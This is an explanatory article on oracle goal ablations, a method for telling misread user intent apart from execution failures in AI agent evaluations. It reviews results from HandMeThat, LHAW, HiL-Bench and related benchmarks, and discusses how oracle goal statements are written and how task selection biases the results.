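# Oracle goal ablations for separating misread intent from execution failures in agent evaluations

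## Two reasons an agent fails, and the test that separates them

An oracle goal ablation is a test for AI agents, meaning language models or other learned policies that take a series of actions to complete a task. The evaluator runs the agent on the same task twice, once with the request as a user would phrase it, so that the agent has to work out what the user wants, and once with the true goal stated. The difference between the two runs estimates how much misunderstanding the user reduces the agent's success. Failures that remain when the goal is stated suggest that the agent has trouble carrying out the task.

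*Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a household example to show how much people leave out when they speak. A person tidying a room has put several books into a box, one by one. She asks a robot, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" "That" could be anything on the sofa, but a robot that has watched the books go into the box can guess that she is collecting books, look for one on the sofa and hand it over. Suppose the robot instead brings her a cushion, or brings nothing. It may have thought she meant the cushion, or it may have settled on the book, failed to find it, and then grabbed whatever was nearest or given up. She cannot tell from the failed attempt which of the two happened, so a test that separates them would be useful.

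The ground-truth goal is the outcome the user wants, as the evaluator defines it before the run for use in scoring. In this example, it is the book in her hand. A failure counts as misread intent if the agent pursued some other goal, and as an execution failure if it pursued the right goal but did not reach it. A grader (a check, a program or another model) decides whether the run succeeded, often by looking only at the result. In the flight-booking example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, whatever the agent told the customer.

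The model also depends on a harness, the software that manages its context and carries out its tool calls, which are requests to outside programs such as a calendar or a search engine. Anthropic points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and harness together. Execution failures therefore include bad plans, misused tools and objects the agent failed to see, as well as harness faults that the model did not cause.

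Reading the record of a failed run is sometimes enough to find the cause, for instance when the agent wrote down what it took the goal to be. But one bad step can cascade into the symptoms that people notice later, as *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) observes in its taxonomy of agent failures, so the visible error may be far from its cause. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) covers a harder case, in which a tool call changes on its way from the model to the tool. Someone reading the log sees the call and its result but not what each layer in between received, and so blames the model. The paper compares its own protocol with Who&When, an earlier method in which a language model reads the log and names the step at fault. Who&When reached an agreement score (kappa, where 0 is chance level) of at most 0.04, against 0.77 for the protocol. The protocol's designers ran the comparison,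 and log readers may well do better where calls arrive intact.

Wan and colleagues faced a different difficulty because a single run could fail in more than one way. They sorted the failures of GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 100 tasks from *HandMeThat* (Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2023), a text-only simulated household built for ambiguous requests. The groups included incorrect intentions, planning failures (such as going to a place where the object was not) and redundant behaviour (such as handing over something that was already where it belonged). Planning failures occurred in about 20% of runs, close to the 20% of runs that the model failed on separate tasks with unambiguous instructions. The failures that remain without ambiguity therefore look like execution failures. An oracle goal ablation makes that comparison on the same tasks.

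### The two conditions

In the inferred-goal condition, the robot has the sentence about the sofa and whatever it can see of the room and the person. In the oracle condition, the evaluator also tells it that the person wants the book. The room, model, harness and grader stay the same. The oracle gap is the success rate in the oracle condition minus the rate in the inferred-goal condition.

A hypothetical agent succeeds on 59 of 100 tasks when it has to infer the goal and on 80 when the evaluator states it. The oracle gap is 21 percentage points, and the 20 runs that fail even with the goal stated are the residual failures. The natural interpretation is that misread intent caused 21 failures and execution problems caused the other 20. An evaluator with only the first figure would know that 41 runs had failed but could not tell how many failed for each reason.

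The 21 points measure how many more successes the agent would get, at its present level of skill, if it always knew the goal. The number of requests it misread could be higher, because a robot that misreads the request and would have dropped the book anyway fails in both conditions. Its run counts as a residual failure and adds nothing to the gap. All of this assumes that stating the goal removes the guesswork and does nothing else, which takes some care to arrange.

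"Oracle" here means a source of truth that the evaluator gives the agent. In software testing, it means a way to tell correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input, and Barr, Harman and colleagues survey ways to automate this in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. In an agent evaluation, the grader does that job. The two meanings are easy to confuse because both depend on the same ground-truth goal, which the grader uses in both conditions and the agent receives in only one. "Ablation" in machine learning usually means removing a component to see how much worse the system performs, but here the evaluator removes the need to infer the goal and expects the score to rise.

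### Earlier experiments with a perfect part

Replacing one stage of a system with a perfect substitute, to see what the other stages still get wrong, is an older idea than today's language-model agents. Misra, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Mapping Instructions to Actions in 3D Environments with Visual Goal Prediction*, did this with an agent that followed written instructions in simulated worlds. One part of their model predicted a goal location from the instruction and a panoramic image, and another generated the movements to get there. On a navigation task, where the agent had to stop within 5 units of the right spot on a field 50 units square, it completed 35.72% of the development examples with its own predicted goals and 94.60% with the true ones. On household instructions, which also involved moving objects and opening cupboards, true goals raised manipulation accuracy only from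 37.53% to 41.07%. An agent that stopped immediately also scored 37.53%. Wrong goals therefore caused nearly all the navigation failures, but the household agent could barely manipulate objects even with the right goals.

The large gap in the navigation result may reflect vague instructions as well as the agent's poor reading of them. On a sample of 100 of these instructions, people completed 63% by the same measure, far less than the agent did when given the true goal. Misra and colleagues think much of the agent's improvement probably came from removing ambiguity that their automatic metric often fails to capture. A follower can stop somewhere that fits the instruction and still be marked wrong.

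More recent experiments have used an oracle for other parts of the task. *Grounding LLM Agents in Business Processes* (2026) describes an "oracle condition" in which two agents received the correct specification for each query, which ruled out a failed search for it as the cause of failure. The agents still completed only 25.6% and 35.9% of their runs, with 78 runs each. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave web agents high-level plans drawn from expert annotations of 104 tasks on live websites. The best of three inexpensive 2025 models succeeded on 36.4% of them. Stronger models would presumably do better, but these three clearly had problems beyond planning. A correct plan also gives an agent much more information than a correct goal. The "Oracle Helper" in *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (2024), a simulated assistant working beside a partner with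 limited abilities, likewise receives more than the partner's true goal. It also has perfect labels for the objects in view and a record of the task's progress, so any advantage it has over ordinary helpers reflects better perception as well as better understanding. An oracle goal ablation is meant to be narrower than these experiments, supplying only the goal.

### The wrong goal and the wrong tool

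When an agent works through software tools, misread intent can look like a mistake about tools. Suppose a user asks an assistant to "take care of this email". The assistant finds the message and correctly calls the delete function, but the user wanted a reply. *GIST-CMTF* (Suresh Babu and Shukla, 2026) calls this wrong-goal execution, meaning that the agent follows a valid sequence of tool calls to a goal the user did not have. The paper distinguishes it from wrong-tool selection, in which the agent knows the goal but picks an incorrect tool for it, such as calling the archive function when it knows the user wants a reply. Wrong-goal execution is a form of misread intent, and wrong-tool selection is a form of execution failure. Making an agent better at choosing tools does not fix wrong-goal execution, and may only help the agent reach the wrong goal more efficiently.

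Suresh Babu and Shukla measured the difference on 120 tasks with simulated tools and seven models. A filter in the harness showed the model only the next tool it needed for a given goal. Agents succeeded in 99.5% of runs when the filter used the annotated true goal, and in 80.1% when it used the system's own top-ranked guess. The 19.4-point gap matches the rate of wrong-goal execution, which they counted separately in the runs that used the guess. On requests that were ambiguous by design, success fell much further, from 99.3% to 52.9%.

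The agreement between the subtraction and the direct count is encouraging, but the setting was about as favourable as possible. The tools returned scripted results, the possible goals came from a controlled set, and the model saw one tool at a time, which left very little room for execution failures. The filter also received the true goal, so the experiment only approximates an oracle goal ablation. The direct count was possible because the system committed to an explicit goal before it acted. Many agents never state their interpretation of a request in a form that can be checked against the truth, and for those agents the comparison between conditions has to replace the direct count.

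### What each diagnosis calls for

Separating the two kinds of failure is useful in practice because they need different repairs. Misread intent calls for training that makes models better at understanding users, or for an interface that gets the missing information from them. There is some evidence for both. When Suresh Babu and Shukla added a step that asked the user a question whenever the goal looked ambiguous, success rose from 80.1% to 97.0% with the same seven models, and wrong-goal execution fell to 2.5%. However, users were asked a needless question in 16.8% of the runs where the request was initially clear. Wan and colleagues trained a small model to identify what the person was asking for before it chose any actions. Its success rate rose from 55.3% to 74.0% on tasks where the person's earlier behaviour revealed the goal.

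None of that helps a robot that knows which book she wants but cannot find it. Execution failures call for work on planning, tool use or perception, and sometimes on the list of actions available to the agent. In the web experiments of Aghzal and colleagues, 34.0% of actions were invalid when the model had to write out each action in full, and 2.0% when it picked from a numbered list of the actions possible on the page. This large improvement had nothing to do with understanding the user. Problems remained, since models that were unsure what to do tended to pick from the list arbitrarily. In the same study, about a third of the best-performing model's actions changed nothing on the page, and asking the user what she meant would not have fixed that.

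## What the oracle tells the agent

A person who asks for help usually has several goals, one inside another. The woman in the sofa example wants a tidy room, which includes having all the books in the box, and right now she wants the robot to hand her the book on the sofa. An evaluator could truthfully give the robot any of these as her goal, but each leaves it a different amount to work out. A robot told that she wants a tidy room still has to guess what "that" refers to, while one told that she wants the book in her hand has nothing left to guess. The oracle gap reflects only the guesswork that the stated goal removes, so its meaning depends on which goal the evaluator states.

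Wan and colleagues built these levels into HandMeThat separately and gave a model the true goal at two of them. The benchmark dates from 2022, and the model was far weaker than today's agents, so the scores are only of historical interest. But few benchmarks separate a goal from a request this precisely, and the results show several ways an oracle can mislead.

### From a goal to a request

Each HandMeThat episode starts with a simulated person in a house that holds about 230 objects. She has an overall goal, G, which the robot never sees. The goals come from BEHAVIOR-100, a collection of human-annotated household tasks, which Wan and colleagues condensed into 69 templates such as "bottling fruit". Filling a template with particular objects gives a logical formula that is true or false of any state of the house. One version of "bottling fruit" is true when all the apples are sliced and in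 a jar. The templates yield more than 300,000 different goals.

A planning program finds a sequence of actions that reaches G, and the simulated person starts to follow it. She stops at a random point, on average after 15 actions of a 25-action plan, and asks for help. The robot has a record of everything she did up to then.

What she wants from the robot is the subgoal, m. She may want it to bring her an object, move an object somewhere, or change an object's state, for instance by cleaning it. The benchmark picks m at random, with a strong preference for subgoals that help a lot and are simple to describe:

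P(m) ∝ exp(3U − 1.5c)

U is the number of actions the robot's help would save her on the way to G, averaged over all the objects that fit the description, and c is the number of details in the description. Suppose she has fruit to slice and the knife is in the sink. "The knife in the sink" saves three actions and uses two details, so it scores 3 × 3 − 1.5 × 2 = 6. "Something in the sink" uses only one detail, but it saves just one action on average because the robot might bring a bowl, so it scores 1.5. She is about 90 times as likely to want the first.

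The utterance, u, is what she says, and it often leaves out part of m. The benchmark generates it with the Rational Speech Acts model, a theory of how speakers decide how much to say. The speaker imagines a listener who hears her words and considers every subgoal consistent with them. She prefers short utterances from which that listener would still recover m. A more sophisticated listener allows for this preference, a more sophisticated speaker allows for that listener, and the calculation goes through ten such rounds. At round k, the speaker's choice follows

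P(u | m) ∝ exp(2[log L(m | u) − c(u)])

where L is the probability that the previous round's listener assigns to m after hearing u. "Bring me the knife in the sink" may shrink to "Bring me the one in the sink" or just "Bring me that".

Unlike the robot, this imagined listener already knows G. Wan and colleagues made this simplification because averaging over all the goals a robot might infer would take too much computation. They acknowledge that it makes some requests too vague for anyone to resolve. An evaluator who tells the robot G is therefore supplying exactly what the speaker assumed the listener knew.

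### Four levels of ambiguity

The benchmark sorts episodes by how much reasoning the request demands. A(u) is the set of specific results that fit the request's words, where one result might be the person holding a particular knife. A(m) is the set of results that satisfy the subgoal, and A(G) is the set of results that help with the overall goal. r is the most probable meaning of the words for a listener who knows G and considers why the speaker chose those words, and A(r) is the set of results that fit r.

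| Level | Definition | What settles the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A(m) = A(u) | The words alone |
| 2 | A(m) = A(u) ∩ A(G) | The words and the overall goal |
| 3 | A(m) = A(r) | The words, the overall goal and the speaker's choice of words |
| 4 | A(m) is smaller than A(r) | Only further information, for example from a question |

Level 3 is the least obvious. In an example from the later paper by Wan and colleagues, there are books all over the room but only one coat, which is on the sofa with one of the books. A person who would be helped by either asks, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" This points to the book, because she could have just asked for the coat, whereas she would need to give a location to pick out a particular book. Level 4 covers cases such as packing a picnic, where any fruit would complete the goal but she wants an apple.

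Under the definitions, knowing G is enough for a perfect reasoner to settle every request up to Level 3, while Level 4 requires m. Neither should make any difference at Level 1. People fell well short of perfect in the original benchmark. With every object visible and one attempt each, they succeeded on 92%, 80%, 36% and 16% of episodes at Levels 1 to 4, though there were only 25 episodes per level.

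### What happened when a model had the true goal

The oracle runs used a sequence-to-sequence network, which reads text and writes the next command, trained to imitate expert demonstrations. Wan and colleagues trained one version on the ordinary input, another with G added and a third with m added, with G and m written as logical formulas. A run succeeded if the robot achieved m within 40 actions. In the fully observable setting, the opening description listed every object in the house. In the partially observable setting, the robot saw only what was at its current location. These are the success rates, in per cent.

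| Setting | Extra input | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully observable | None | 22.4 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Fully observable | Goal G | 17.9 | 10.4 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Fully observable | Subgoal m | 25.9 | 13.2 | 14.0 | 15.3 |
| Partially observable | None | 25.5 | 10.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| Partially observable | Goal G | 21.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| Partially observable | Subgoal m | 22.0 | 15.7 | 11.4 | 13.4 |

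At Level 4 in the fully observable setting, telling the agent the person's goal added 2.5 points, and telling it the subgoal added almost 10. Both were true, so an evaluator who tried only one would have reached a very different estimate of how much misread intent lowers the score, depending on which they tried. The subgoal helps more because it saves the agent an inference. A robot that knows the person is bottling fruit still has to work out that the knife is needed.

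The grader checks m, so m is the ground-truth goal and the proper oracle. Stating G gives the robot useful context, but the robot still has to do part of the inference. A robot that took G as its instructions might slice and bottle the fruit itself, never hand over the knife, and fail.

At Level 1, where there is nothing to infer, adding the goal lowered success by 4.5 points in both settings. The extra formula may have taken up some of the network's limited capacity. Wan and colleagues suspect a capacity problem is why the model without an oracle did slightly better at Levels 1 and 2 when it could see fewer objects. If the formula does harm at Level 1, it could do similar harm at the other levels and hide some of the benefit of knowing the goal. Unambiguous tasks are therefore a useful control, because an oracle that changes the score on them is doing something besides resolving ambiguity.

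Wan and colleagues write that all results except Level 1 improved significantly with the oracle information, but their figures do not quite support this. In the partially observable setting, providing the goal lowered the Level 2 result from 10.4% to 8.2% and raised the Level 4 result only from 5.3% to 5.5%. Every subgoal result above Level 1 did at least improve.

Whether these differences are more than chance depends on the number of episodes. The 1,000 test episodes are split across four levels, which have 257, 249, 258 and 236 episodes. At Level 4, the 2.5-point gain from the goal amounts to 19 successes instead of 13. Wan and colleagues trained each version three times, and success rates usually varied by less than one point. This variation shows how much the results depend on the training run, but a different sample of episodes could change them by more.

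If we treat the episodes as independent, the standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) is roughly 2.3 points for the Level 4 gain and 3.5 points for the Level 1 drop in the fully observable setting. Neither difference is clearly distinguishable from chance. The gains from the subgoal at Levels 3 and 4 are much less likely to be due to chance, since they are 7 to 10 points and at least three standard errors in both settings.

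The subgoal rows also show why the two conditions need to use the same tasks. Once the robot has m, ambiguity should no longer separate the levels. But in the fully observable setting, the model succeeded on 25.9% of Level 1 episodes and 13% to 15% of episodes at the other levels, so the levels probably differ in other ways. One difference may be the kind of request, since "bring me" requests make up 68% of the test episodes at Level 1 and 33% at Level 3. Someone who compared those two levels without an oracle would attribute an 18-point drop to ambiguity, but stating the subgoal on the Level 3 episodes recovered only 10 points.

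Even with the exact subgoal, the model failed at least about three-quarters of the time. The tasks were feasible, since a hand-written program with a built-in planner and direct access to the state of the house solved 94.9% of Level 1. The network carried out subgoals poorly, so better information could do little to raise its success rate.

### The same oracle on the revised benchmark

Wan and colleagues later released a second version of HandMeThat to deal with the requests that nobody could resolve. It has 116,146 episodes and 25 goal templates, and every request is a "bring me" request. They repeated the oracle runs on it.

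| Setting | Extra input | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully observable | None | 30.4 | 28.8 | 12.8 | 14.8 |
| Fully observable | Goal | 26.0 | 34.8 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| Fully observable | Subgoal | 69.1 | 67.2 | 30.4 | 31.6 |
| Partially observable | None | 30.4 | 31.2 | 16.4 | 12.0 |
| Partially observable | Goal | 29.8 | 31.6 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| Partially observable | Subgoal | 29.8 | 40.0 | 28.0 | 28.4 |

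Giving the agent the goal now raised scores at every level above Level 1, including by 6 to 12 points at Levels 3 and 4. It lowered the Level 1 score again, which makes the earlier drop a little more believable.

The subgoal had a much stranger effect. In the fully observable setting, it raised Level 2 by 38 points, but it also raised Level 1, where the requests are unambiguous, by 39. The network may have misread even plain English, in which case the gap does reflect misread intent, though ambiguity did not cause it. Or a formula that names the kind of object may be easier than a sentence to match against a list of more than 200 objects. The second explanation would fit the partially observable setting, where there is no such list and the subgoal did not improve Level 1. Either way, an evaluator with only the Level 2 result would probably have wrongly attributed the gain to ambiguity.

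The meaning of "subgoal" may also have changed. The revised data has a new label with that name, for the part of the overall goal that the current request serves. In the sofa example, that would be "all the books are in the box", while m in the original sense would be "the person is holding the book". If the new runs used this label, as seems likely, the robot still had to work out which action the person wanted. Because words like "goal" and "subgoal" can mean different things, evaluators should publish the exact statement they gave the agent.

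### Adding to the request or replacing it

The evaluator also has to decide whether to keep the user's original request. In the HandMeThat runs, the model received the formula along with the request and the record of the person's actions. The alternative is to replace the request with the true goal, much as FISER, a later method by Wan and colleagues, replaces an ambiguous instruction with the task it has inferred.

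Replacing the request with the oracle goal can remove information that the agent needs. "Could you pass that from the sofa?" is vague about the object but clear about its location. If the evaluator replaces it with "The person wants to be holding the book", the robot has to search the room. It may then fail in the oracle condition because it no longer has the location, which makes the gap between the two conditions too small. Real requests often contain other such details, like a deadline or a file name.

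Adding the goal avoids that loss, so it is usually the safer choice. It does make the input longer, and it gives the agent two descriptions of what the user wants. This is harmless when the second only fills in what the first left open. But if a user asks for the red folder and actually wants the blue one, the descriptions contradict each other, and the agent might reasonably follow the user's own words. The evaluator then needs to tell the agent which description takes priority, or replace the request and carry over its remaining details.

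The effect of this choice also depends on the level of the goal. An evaluator can add G to a request and still leave the robot with a sensible task, helping with the request in light of that plan. Replacing the request with G changes the task, because the robot is no longer told that the person asked for anything in particular.

### Supplying the goal at test time or in training

HandMeThat's oracle rows come from separate models trained with the goal given as a logical formula. Wan and colleagues had little choice, since a small network that had never seen such a formula in training could hardly have used one in the test. But a model trained with the goal is a different agent. It may learn to rely on the formula and less on the request, or it may get better at finding and moving objects because the goal makes its training examples easier to learn from. The difference between the oracle rows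 and the others mixes these effects with the value of knowing the goal.

Training with the goal estimates how well an agent could do if users reliably stated their goals precisely. Supplying the goal only at test time estimates how much performance an existing agent loses by having to infer it, which is the purpose of an oracle goal ablation. The test-time version is easy to run on agents built on current language models because they can use an added sentence without retraining.

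An agent may ignore or misunderstand a test-time oracle's goal statement if it is not used to goals in that form, and the gap will then be too small. Stating the goal in ordinary language, where user instructions normally appear, reduces this risk. The gap can also be too large. FISER's planner, for example, trains on true goals but receives predicted ones at test time, so part of any improvement from giving it true goals would come from matching its training conditions.

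### Writing the statement

The oracle should describe the end state the user wants, in terms the user would recognise, and leave out the method. HandMeThat's overall goals have this form. For example, the formula for boxing up books requires a box with all the books in it, but omits the steps for getting them there, which a plan or hint would include.

Stating the goal in the user's terms keeps it from becoming too specific. A person who wants "a large ceramic plate" does not care whether she gets the one labeled plate 93 in the simulator. If the evaluator names plate 93, the agent no longer has to find a plate that fits her description, which was part of the task. HandMeThat's subgoals mostly avoid this problem because they describe objects by their properties, but one of those properties can be a location. When the person says "Bring me that" and the subgoal is "the knife in the sink",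 the oracle tells a robot that cannot see the sink where to look, as well as what she wants.

The statement can also be too broad. "The person wants a tidy room" is true, but the robot could tidy for an hour and still not give her the book. Evaluators can catch both problems by checking that a result passes the grader if and only if it fits the statement. If the agent also needs background or constraints that the request omitted, evaluators can supply them in a separate condition so that their effect isn't mistaken for the goal's.

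For the assistant that deleted an email when the user wanted a reply, a suitable statement would be "The user wants the sender to receive a reply accepting the invitation", if that is the outcome the grader checks. "Open the message, call the reply function and write that the user accepts" describes the same outcome, but it also does part of the agent's work by listing the steps.

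## Choosing tasks the agent can do and whose goal it can infer

Even with a well-written goal statement, the gap between the agent's two runs is misleading if the task is unsuitable. If the woman wants one particular book from the sofa, and nothing she has said or done shows which, a robot that brings a different book failed because it lacked a fact that the oracle supplies, not because it misunderstood her. If the robot cannot grip books at all, it fails whether or not it knows what she wants, so the evaluator cannot use its two runs to measure how well it understood her. The evaluator therefore needs tasks whose goal the agent could have inferred, and which it can complete once it knows the goal.

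### Where the missing information is

A goal is recoverable if a competent reader could work it out from information that the agent has or can obtain. Often the context is enough. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), Scale AI's benchmark of deliberately incomplete requests, gives the example of a request for a payroll spreadsheet. The request refers to an attendance file and a list of salary rates, and specifies columns called "Name" and "Total Earnings". The instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings was removed, but the column heading makes that step fairly clear.

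In other cases, only the user can supply the missing information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) describes a database question about the number of "quick pit stops", where nothing defines how short a stop must be to count as quick. The user presumably has a threshold in mind, which an agent can learn if it is able to ask.

An agent that cannot ask has no way to recover that goal. In LHAW, Pu and colleagues deleted the colour from a request to change the background colour of some header cells. An agent that cannot ask has to guess the colour, much as the robot at Level 4 of HandMeThat has to guess which fruit the person would like. Whether a goal is recoverable therefore depends on the agent's tools as well as on the request.

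When the context is enough to infer the goal, the oracle gap estimates how much an agent's success rate drops because it misreads intent. When the goal can't be recovered from the context, the gap measures how much the missing information would help, and even an agent that read the request perfectly would have this gap. For example, HiL-Bench includes only tasks that its reference models passed at most 5% of the time without asking questions. Given all the information, the four models tested solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks. Subtracting one figure from the other gives a gap of more than 80 points, almost none of which the models could have closed by reading the request more carefully.

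### Asking the user as a third condition

For goals that only the user can supply, evaluators can add a condition in which the agent has the incomplete request and a tool for asking questions. Trinh and colleagues did this on 300 tasks, half of them database queries and half software changes. In each task, annotators had hidden three to five pieces of information, called blockers. A separate language model compares each of the agent's questions with the list of blockers. It returns the hidden answer if the question targets one of them, and "irrelevant question" otherwise.

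The benchmark counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds (pass@3). Claude Opus 4.6, one of the leading models of early 2026, solved 90.7% of the database tasks when given all the information and 39.3% when it had to ask for it. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3%. Almost no attempts succeed without asking, so 39.3% is roughly the share of tasks Claude solved by asking questions. It lost the other 51 points by not asking, asking about the wrong thing, or failing to use the answer, all of which a better agent could have avoided.

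An agent fails the task if it misses a single blocker, so the scores understate how well it asked questions. Claude resolved 61.2% of the blockers in the database tasks. If it had an independent 61% chance of resolving each one, it would resolve all four in a typical task in about 14% of attempts.

Many blockers become apparent only once the agent starts work. When Trinh and colleagues removed Claude's tools for exploring the database but still let it ask questions, the share of blockers it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. Someone who judges whether the goal is recoverable from the request alone would probably miss many of the same blockers.

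Scores in this condition also depend on how the simulated user answers. In *InteractComp*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote 210 search questions, each describing an obscure answer only by features it shares with a better-known one. The simulated user knows the distinguishing details but can reply only "yes", "no" or "I don't know". GPT-5 answered 13.7% correctly when it could search and ask, and 67.9% when it received the details at the start. Letting the user answer freely raised accuracy from 13.7% to 25.7%, so the restricted replies account for some of the loss. Reluctance to ask also contributes, since forcing GPT-5 to ask at least eight questions before answering doubled its accuracy from 20% to 40% in a separate test. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) likewise describes partial recovery through questions as the usual finding in earlier work.

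### Checking that a goal is recoverable

The most direct way to check whether the goal can be inferred is to give people exactly what the agent has, including its search tools and any record of earlier events, and have them write down the goal before they see the official one. This takes several people, because one person may overlook a clue. If most of them name the official goal, a competent reader can infer it. If their answers vary widely, the request is probably missing information. If they agree on a different goal, the official one may be wrong.

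Deng and colleagues checked for the opposite property, that nobody could answer a question without asking for more information. Independent annotators first confirmed that each question had exactly one valid answer when combined with the hidden details. At least two annotators then paraphrased the question and checked whether the list of possible answers stayed the same, to show that the ambiguity came from missing facts and not from awkward phrasing. The team also looked through the first five pages of Google results by hand. Finally, three models tried each question without asking anything, and the annotators revised it if two or more succeeded. An evaluator who wants goals that the agent can infer from context can run the same checks and keep the questions that two or more models answer without asking.

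Trial runs are cheaper than human solvers, but they are better at showing that a goal can be inferred than that it can't. If an agent succeeds, it either inferred the goal or guessed it, and repeated runs make lucky guesses easier to spot. Failure is harder to interpret because the agent may have missed a clue that was there, or understood the request and made a mistake later.

### How LHAW removes information

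LHAW uses trial runs to sort its requests, and its results show how much those labels can establish. Pu and colleagues started with complete requests from three existing benchmarks. TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company, SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real code, and MCP-Atlas tests whether agents can use a wide range of software tools. A language model divided each request into segments and assigned each segment to one of four types.

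| Type of information | Request with something missing | What the agent does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Write the summary." | What to summarise, for whom and at what length |
| Constraint | "Book a reasonable flight." | The budget |
| Input | "Use the latest dataset." | Which dataset, and where it is |
| Context | "Send the report to the team." | Which team, and by email or chat |

The model also scored each segment 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality (how badly the task would go without it) and for guessability (how easily an agent could guess it). Pu and colleagues ranked segments by criticality × (1 − guessability). The required name of an output file, which the agent has to be told, scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. The name of an input file that the agent could find by listing a folder scores 0.5.

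For the released benchmark, the model deleted one or two segments from each request. Pu and colleagues also tried replacing segments with vague wording, which was harder for the agent. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6% of requests from TheAgentCompany after deletions and 19.2% after vague replacements. Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "the file" leads the agent to make a confident wrong assumption, whereas an obvious gap may alert it that something is missing.

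They then ran an agent several times on each shortened request and compared the final states using the tasks' own checkpoints. A shortened request is **benign** if every run succeeds, which suggests that the agent can reliably infer what is missing. It is **divergent** if at least one run succeeds but the runs end in different states, and **outcome-critical** if every run fails.

The remaining class, **new task**, covers deletions that leave a complete request for a different task. If "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users", an agent that lists everyone has fulfilled the request, but the grader still checks for the age limit. When all the runs failed in the same way, a language model judged whether they had correctly completed the task as now written. Pu and colleagues discarded the new-task variants. Of 233 candidates from TheAgentCompany, 146 were outcome-critical,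 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks.

The final benchmark has 285 variants, with 100 each from MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro and 85 from TheAgentCompany. Pu and colleagues chose the mix of classes, which is 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign variants. They tested models from late 2025 with and without a tool for asking a simulated user questions. These are the pass@3 scores on MCP-Atlas, in per cent.

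| Model | Full request | One segment removed | One removed, can ask | Two segments removed | Two removed, can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 60.5 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 50.0 | 71.1 | 43.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 40.3 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 44.7 | 76.3 | 35.5 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 52.6 | 63.2 | 38.7 | 66.1 |

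When they could not ask, all the models did worse with two segments missing than with one, and all of them recovered a good part of the loss by asking. When they could ask, four of the five scored higher with two segments missing than with one. Each MCP-Atlas variant comes from a different task, so the columns for one and two segments compare about 38 tasks with 62 others. The second group may be easier once the agent has the information, which could explain the higher scores.

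Some of the gain from asking may also come from a hint. Pu and colleagues gave the agent the tool along with a warning that the task might be missing critical information and that an automatic grader would look for exact answers. This warning may make the agent search its surroundings more carefully even if it never asks a question. A cleaner comparison would give the same warning in both conditions.

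### What the classes can and cannot measure

Outcome-critical variants are defined as those the agent failed in every trial run. A low score on them therefore largely reflects how they were selected and is weak evidence of how well the agent infers goals. On MCP-Atlas, every model solved at most 14% of the outcome-critical variants without asking, and at least 90% of the benign ones. The average depends heavily on how many of each the benchmark contains, and including more outcome-critical variants would produce a larger gap for the same agent.

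The outcome-critical label also doesn't show that the goal is unrecoverable. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 solved none of the 31 outcome-critical variants and all of the 69 others, which is what would happen if its own trial runs had determined the labels. But without asking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of those 31 variants, Gemini 3 Flash 39% and Gemini 3 Pro 26%. Either these models worked out the missing information from the surrounding code, or they didn't need it. If GPT-5.2's runs did determine the labels, its overall score of 69% is just the share of variants that Pu and colleagues selected from the other two classes.

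GPT-5.2 also solved fewer of the outcome-critical tasks when given the full request: 72%, compared with 84% of the divergent tasks and all of the benign ones. Choosing variants because an agent failed on them therefore partly selects tasks that are hard for the agent even when the request is complete.

Divergent variants are more informative about inference because success is possible but far from certain. Their runs may still end differently because of ordinary execution errors, so this class, like the others, needs a comparison with the full request.

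LHAW's full request is a broader oracle than a goal statement, since it also restores file locations, constraints and background knowledge. On SWE-Bench Pro, all four models did worst when the deletion removed part of the goal. Sonnet 4.5 solved 64.3% of those variants, compared with 91.3% of the variants missing an input. An evaluator interested in misread intent could start with the goal deletions.

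### The price of selecting for competence

When too many tasks are beyond the agent's ability, the gap is small no matter how well the agent infers goals, as happened with the weak network in HandMeThat. Evaluators therefore often keep only tasks the agent has already shown it can do. Trinh and colleagues looked for tasks that leading models solved about 85% of the time with full information. For SWE-Bench Pro and MCP-Atlas, Pu and colleagues required each of three reference models to solve a task at least once in three attempts.

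Such a filter inflates the scores of the tasks that get through it. Take a task on which the agent has a 30% chance of success per run. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three runs is

1 − 0.7³ = 0.657

so the task passes the filter 65.7% of the time. When it does, its recorded pass@3 is 100%, because that is what passing means. If the evaluator repeats the three runs with exactly the same request, the expected score is 65.7% again. Someone who compares the recorded 100% with fresh runs on an ambiguous request will see a drop of 34 points even if the ambiguity did no harm whatsoever.

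The average inflation is smaller when the pool also contains easier tasks. Suppose half the tasks have a 30% chance of success per run and half have an 80% chance. The filter keeps about 66% of the hard tasks and 99% of the easy ones. The surviving tasks score about 86% on a rerun, so selection alone produces a 14-point gap.

LHAW may contain an example. Pu and colleagues filtered the MCP-Atlas tasks using Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and all three have a baseline of exactly 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were not used in the filter, have baselines of 87% and 93%. The 100% scores may be the filter runs themselves, but the paper does not say whether the baselines were rerun. The other two models could also have scored lower because they are weaker.

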